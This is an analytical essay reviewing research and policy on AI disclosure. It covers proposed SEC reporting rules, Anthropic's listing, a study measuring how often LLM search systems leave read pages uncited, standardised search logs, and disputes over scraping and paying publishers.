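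Strauss and colleagues write that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", but they cite only the 2023 rule itself, which doesn't show what effect it had. They have better evidence for a gap in AI reporting. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. An OpenAI model classified 67% of those with enough text as positive, 18% as negative and the rest as neutral.

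Most of the filings used a voluntary catch-all category, which suggests that companies were unsure where AI news belonged. The positive tone is harder to interpret because the paper gives no comparable figure for 8-K filings in general, and companies may announce more good news than bad on every subject.

### A lending error under the proposed rule

Suppose a listed lender makes $400 million a year, and an update to its AI model causes it to underprice risky loans for three weeks. Staff notice that loan approvals are far above their normal range. Under the proposal, this departure would prompt an internal review but would not determine whether the event was material.

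The lender's lawyers estimate a 50% chance of losing $80 million. The expected loss is $40 million, a tenth of annual profit, and they conclude that a reasonable investor would want to know. If the AI rule copied the cyber rule, the lender would have four business days from that conclusion, not from the faulty update, to report the failure and its effect on Form 8-K. It would also explain in its next 10-K how it tests and supervises the model.

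At a bank that earns $40 billion a year, the same $40 million is 0.1% of profit and might never appear in a filing. The largest companies would therefore tend to report the fewest incidents. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company each made 9 to 14 of the filings in the dataset. Strauss and colleagues see this as a reason for the annual section, which would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong.

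If the update instead made the smaller lender reject 5,000 creditworthy applicants, the applicants would be harmed, but the expected cost to the lender would be $1 million, or 0.25% of its profit. Unless the lender expected a lawsuit, a regulator's attention or a scandal, it could reasonably decide that investors do not need to know.

This is the main weakness of the proposal as a way to protect the public. Strauss and colleagues reply in part that public harm often becomes a financial risk. They cite the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that a court allowed to proceed against Character.AI and Google in May 2025. But lawsuits come after the harm, and many people who are harmed never sue.

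They also concede that "no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk" and that company reports cannot fully deal with opaque or unpredictable systems. They describe the European Union's AI Act as a complement to financial reporting. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Such a duty fits the rejected applicants' case better because it does not depend on what investors care about.

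### The SEC's response since 2025

The SEC does not appear to have adopted any of the proposed AI reporting requirements. In December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and separately report its material effects on operations and on consumers. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) points out that the recommendation was not a rule, and neither was a June 2024 staff statement that existing requirements could cover AI.

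Enforcement is closer to what Strauss and colleagues wanted. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that its main concern was accuracy. In 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over misleading claims about their use of AI. However, punishing false statements does not address the problem of companies that disclose very little.

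The SEC has also retreated from parts of the model. In November 2025 it dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds, which cyber executives and lawyers had widely criticised as overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC*. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* describes suggestions for cutting company reporting, including simplifying the annual cyber section that the AI section would copy.

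In May 2026 the SEC proposed repealing its 2024 climate disclosure rules (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026), which the working paper also cites as a precedent. The same month it proposed letting companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly, according to CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026). Strauss and colleagues had argued that if quarterly reports were dropped, companies should have to report important events more fully in exchange. A new AI item would be one way to do that, but the SEC's recent proposals mostly remove requirements.

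Both sides appeal to materiality but still disagree on what companies should have to report. Strauss and colleagues quote the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, on the principle and want more events to count as material. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins uses the principle to argue for shorter reports, and cites the warning in *TSC Industries v. Northway* against burying shareholders in trivial information.

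### Private companies and Anthropic's listing

In 2025 none of these duties would have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both were private. Before 2012 a company generally had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders of record. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's wealth or income tests, and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. An investment vehicle that pools money from 300 people can count as one shareholder.

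Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind each vehicle and narrowing the exemption for employees. They also suggest a cap on private fundraising, for example $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so under that cap it would have had to report after raising less than 1% of that amount.

Anthropic went public without any such reform. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that it began trading on 19 November 2026 at that valuation. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

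Anthropic's filings show how much a private company can withhold. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. These commitments matter to suppliers and to shareholders of Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, but the company had no duty to publish regular accounts until it chose to sell shares to the public. Any large developer that stays private can still avoid that duty.

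The filings give mixed evidence on whether disclosure to investors also informs the public about danger. Mowshowitz found that the October version mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He takes the danger very seriously, and he thought the filing was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". But he also found in it that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI and that the company expected to lose to rivals otherwise, which is important information for the public.

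Strauss and colleagues expect disclosure to discipline companies as well as inform people, because investors charge more to fund badly managed risks. Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to discipline it by voting. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Shareholders can still sell, and the threat of selling has some influence on a company that has promised to spend far more than it has raised.

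## AI systems and the web pages they use

Many AI systems search the web before answering a question. Publishers have their own reason to want records from AI companies, because they have no good way of knowing how often their pages influence the answers. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that AI systems read with the pages they credited. Moure is the last of its five authors.

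The journal version came out in 2026 in *Data & Policy*, not *Knowledge-Based Systems*. According to its contribution statement, Strauss and O'Reilly conceived the study, Jangho Yang of the University of Waterloo designed the method and ran the analysis with Strauss, and Rosenblat prepared the data. The SSRC also credits Rosenblat with assembling the dataset. The statement lists Moure only under drafting and editing, which all five authors shared, so the statistics are mainly other people's work.

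### Measuring the attribution gap

The attribution gap is the number of relevant pages a system read for an answer minus the number it cited. If an assistant reads ten relevant pages to recommend a bicycle and cites four of them, the attribution gap is six.

Strauss and colleagues count a link as a citation only if the page also appears in the system's search log, and they discard numbered references that lead nowhere. They do not check whether a cited page supports the answer or whether the system had permission to read it.

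The answers come from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and compare the replies. In March and April 2025, 3,642 users asked roughly 7,000 questions, which gave the team 13,929 usable answers. These came from 11 models in the OpenAI GPT-4o, Google Gemini and Perplexity Sonar families, all of which could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
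| No page in the search log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of any gap, standard question | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Expected gap, standard question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The second and third rows overlap because an answer with an empty log cannot contain a citation under the study's rules. Empty logs account for nearly all of GPT-4o's uncited answers. Among answers with at least one logged page, GPT-4o cited nothing in 67 of 4,030, while Gemini cited nothing in 1,381 of 1,577.

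Strauss and colleagues count answering without a search as a form of exploitation, because the model relies on text from its training and sends nobody to a website. They open with the economist Joan Robinson's remark that being exploited is less miserable than not being exploited at all. But some questions don't need a source. Games and creative writing had one of the highest rates of uncited answers, at 40%, and someone who asks for a limerick probably doesn't want citations. The attribution gap doesn't capture this kind of exploitation, because an answer written without a search has a gap of zero, the same as one that credits every page.

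The last two rows of the table come from a statistical model with two parts, known as a hurdle model. The first part estimates the chance that an answer leaves any page uncited. The second uses only the answers that do leave pages out, and estimates how many. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap:

expected gap = chance of any gap × average gap when there is one

For Gemini, this is 0.703 × 4.3, or about three pages. The split is useful because 39% of all answers had no gap, while some others had large ones. Both parts adjust for the topic and length of the answer, and the second also adjusts for the number of pages in the log.

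Sonar's expected gap is about three for the "standard question", which is about current affairs, with five pages in the log and an answer of about 2,000 characters. Its median gap was five because it usually read ten pages. The project's publicity mixed up these figures. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (SSRC, 2025), a newsletter post about the study, Moure and three of her co-authors write that Sonar opens about ten pages per query and leaves three uncited on average, but five would be closer for a typical ten-page search.

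### What the logs leave out

GPT-4o's small gap probably reflects its logging more than its citations. If the assistant in the bicycle example had logged only the four pages it cited, its gap would have been zero, even though it had read ten. Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI trims its logs in roughly this way. About 7% of GPT-4o's links went to pages missing from its log, and OpenAI's own search product showed far more site visits when the team tried it. The links are weaker evidence, because a model can also reproduce a web address from its training data.

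The study can also overstate how many relevant sources a company leaves uncredited, because it treats every page the company logs as relevant, including marginal results. Perplexity may look worse than OpenAI partly because it disclosed more.

The 92% figure for Gemini also calls for caution. The team looked for links in the text that each company's API returned, but people usually see answers in an app, which can list sources beside the text. The team would have missed those sources. The figure shows that Gemini's API text rarely contained links, but it is weaker evidence of how often people using Google's own products saw a source.

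All these results are for systems from early 2025. The journal version uses the same answers, and there appears to be no public repeat of the measurement on later models. A software update can change how a product cites sources, so the ranking of the three families may well be out of date.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Strauss and colleagues also used LMArena's pairs of answers to estimate "citation efficiency", the number of extra citations a model gives for each extra page it opens. For each pair, they compared the difference in citations with the difference in pages opened, adjusting for the topic, the length of the answers and the opposing model. The estimates ranged from 0.19 extra citations per page for the least efficient model to 0.45 for the most efficient.

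They conclude that attribution depends on design choices, because models from the same company differed more from one another than the companies did. Sonar's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored about 0.44, compared with about 0.19 for its lowest-scoring version. Telling GPT-4o which country the user was in raised its score from 0.39 to 0.43, though the team could not explain why.

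However, the measure does not isolate one model's behaviour, because it uses differences between two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the best performers, at about 0.43, although the two Gemini models together cited nothing in 92% of their answers. If Gemini's opponent reads more pages and cites more of them, the differences in pages read and pages cited move together, even if Gemini never cites anything.

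The comparison between Sonar models is more reliable because they presumably faced a similar mix of opponents. It supports the claim that a company can improve its citations by changing how its system searches. The full range, from 0.19 to 0.45, is much weaker evidence about which models treat publishers fairly.

### A standard search log

The remedy is a standard record of each search, which every company would provide through its API. It would show the user's query, the pages the system retrieved, how it ranked them and which ones it cited. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs, already has naming rules for AI systems that could support such a record.

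Each page would carry an identifier and a relevance score assigned by the system from the search to the final answer. The identifier is usually a hash, a short code computed from the page's address. A publisher could compute the hash of its own page's address, look for it in the log, and see whether the system had ranked the page highly but not cited it.

Adding these fields takes little work. In LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, it takes one extra line of code. This doesn't solve the problem with GPT-4o, though, because a company could leave pages out of a correctly formatted log, and a hash only helps to identify pages that are in the log. To find missing pages, somebody such as an auditor would still have to compare the published log with the company's internal records.

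In the journal version, the authors acknowledge that an outside audit would fail if companies trimmed their logs, and they doubt that every company will volunteer full ones. Google has the least reason to, because it owns both the leading search engine and a leading family of AI models, and publishers could use the figures to demand more money. A smaller company such as Perplexity might gain trust by being open. The authors want business customers to require search logs in their contracts and regulators to make them compulsory. In the newsletter post, Moure and her co-authors advise publishers to demand verifiable logs before signing licensing deals, because publishers cannot otherwise check whether an AI company is keeping to the terms.

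### Traffic and income

The post also argues that when a link is missing, the publisher loses traffic and the creator loses revenue. That is true only if enough readers would have clicked the link. The newsletter Writers Bloc cites a Pew Research Center analysis of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it did not. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. But Google's summaries usually include links, so links alone evidently don't restore all the lost traffic. Fast Company Middle East also reports that human attention to websites drops sharply when people search through AI.

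Some website owners don't mind if an AI system answers questions using their pages. O'Reilly describes asking Google about parking at Dulles airport, near Washington, and getting a good answer from its AI overview. The airport wants people to find the car park and does not need them to visit its website. But a newspaper that depends on advertising or subscriptions has paid for the reporting and loses the visit.

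Neither version of the study measures clicks or income. The authors propose that credit should lead to payment. If search logs showed publishers how often their pages contributed to answers, publishers could charge royalties or take a share of revenue. The authors see shopping as the best place to start, because the attribution gap there was 76% larger than for other subjects and the lost money is easier to identify. For example, a site that reviews headphones may earn a fee when a reader follows its link to a shop.

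This is a sensible answer, but it doesn't set a price. A log can show that an assistant read a review, and perhaps how relevant the assistant rated it, but the publisher and the AI company still have to agree on what that is worth. The journal version also discloses that O'Reilly, as a publisher, has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Moure raised the subject with publishers in October 2025. Writers Bloc reports that its author met her that month in Madrid at the congress of FIPP, an international association of media companies, but does not mention her giving a talk. The congress was scheduled for 21 to 23 October (FIPP, 2025), and FIPP counted more than 500 media leaders in attendance. Writers Bloc quotes her summary of the publishers' problem: "How can you track usage, and send a bill?"

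### Scraping and permission

A publisher can charge for its pages only if it can identify who is reading them and refuse those who won't pay. O'Reilly, Moure and Strauss wrote about unauthorised copying in a November 2025 newsletter post, *If Humans Can See It, Bots Can Steal It*. To display a page, a website sends its contents to the visitor's browser. A program can request the same contents and save them, which is known as scraping.

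Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated programs should not visit, but a program can ignore the file and still load those pages. Google, Meta and Perplexity have told developers that they may disregard the file when an AI agent is fetching a page for a particular user, according to Fast Company Middle East. They argue that the agent is acting for a person, as a browser does.

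That argument is somewhat convincing when someone asks an assistant to read one article aloud. It is less convincing when the assistant reads ten articles and writes a replacement for all of them, because the publishers then pay to serve the pages without getting a human reader. A site can require visitors to log in, but that also puts off people who would have read it for free.

The project's newsletter covered the subject again in February 2026 in *Dangerously Skip Permissions*. The SSRC describes the post as a pragmatic case against scraping the open web and an account of how protocols that shape markets could make agents safer. The post is consistent with the case for open protocols that Moure helped make in 2025.

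Engineers and companies have begun to build ways for AI systems to pay for access to web pages. Mark Nottingham, who has worked on internet standards for more than 25 years, co-wrote a draft specification under which AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, would pay publishers for access. He discussed web standards at the AI Disclosures Project's Bellagio meeting in 2026. Other participants there considered Microsoft's marketplace for publishers' content and watched an agent use MCP to fetch web pages with credit and payment attached. Even so, the project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* calls the ways of recognising and rewarding such content "underdeveloped".

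In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to proposed standards that would let websites verify a bot's identity cryptographically. Sites could then admit only approved bots and charge them for entry, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that cannot pay. The large AI companies could afford the fees, so a system meant to make them pay might also protect them from new competitors.

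This is awkward for Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, who had criticised Reddit and Twitter for putting their APIs behind paywalls. Their two positions are compatible when the data clearly belongs to someone. It is reasonable for users to move their own messages to another service for free and for a newspaper to charge for its articles. A Reddit discussion is a harder case, because thousands of users wrote it without pay and the company sells access to it.
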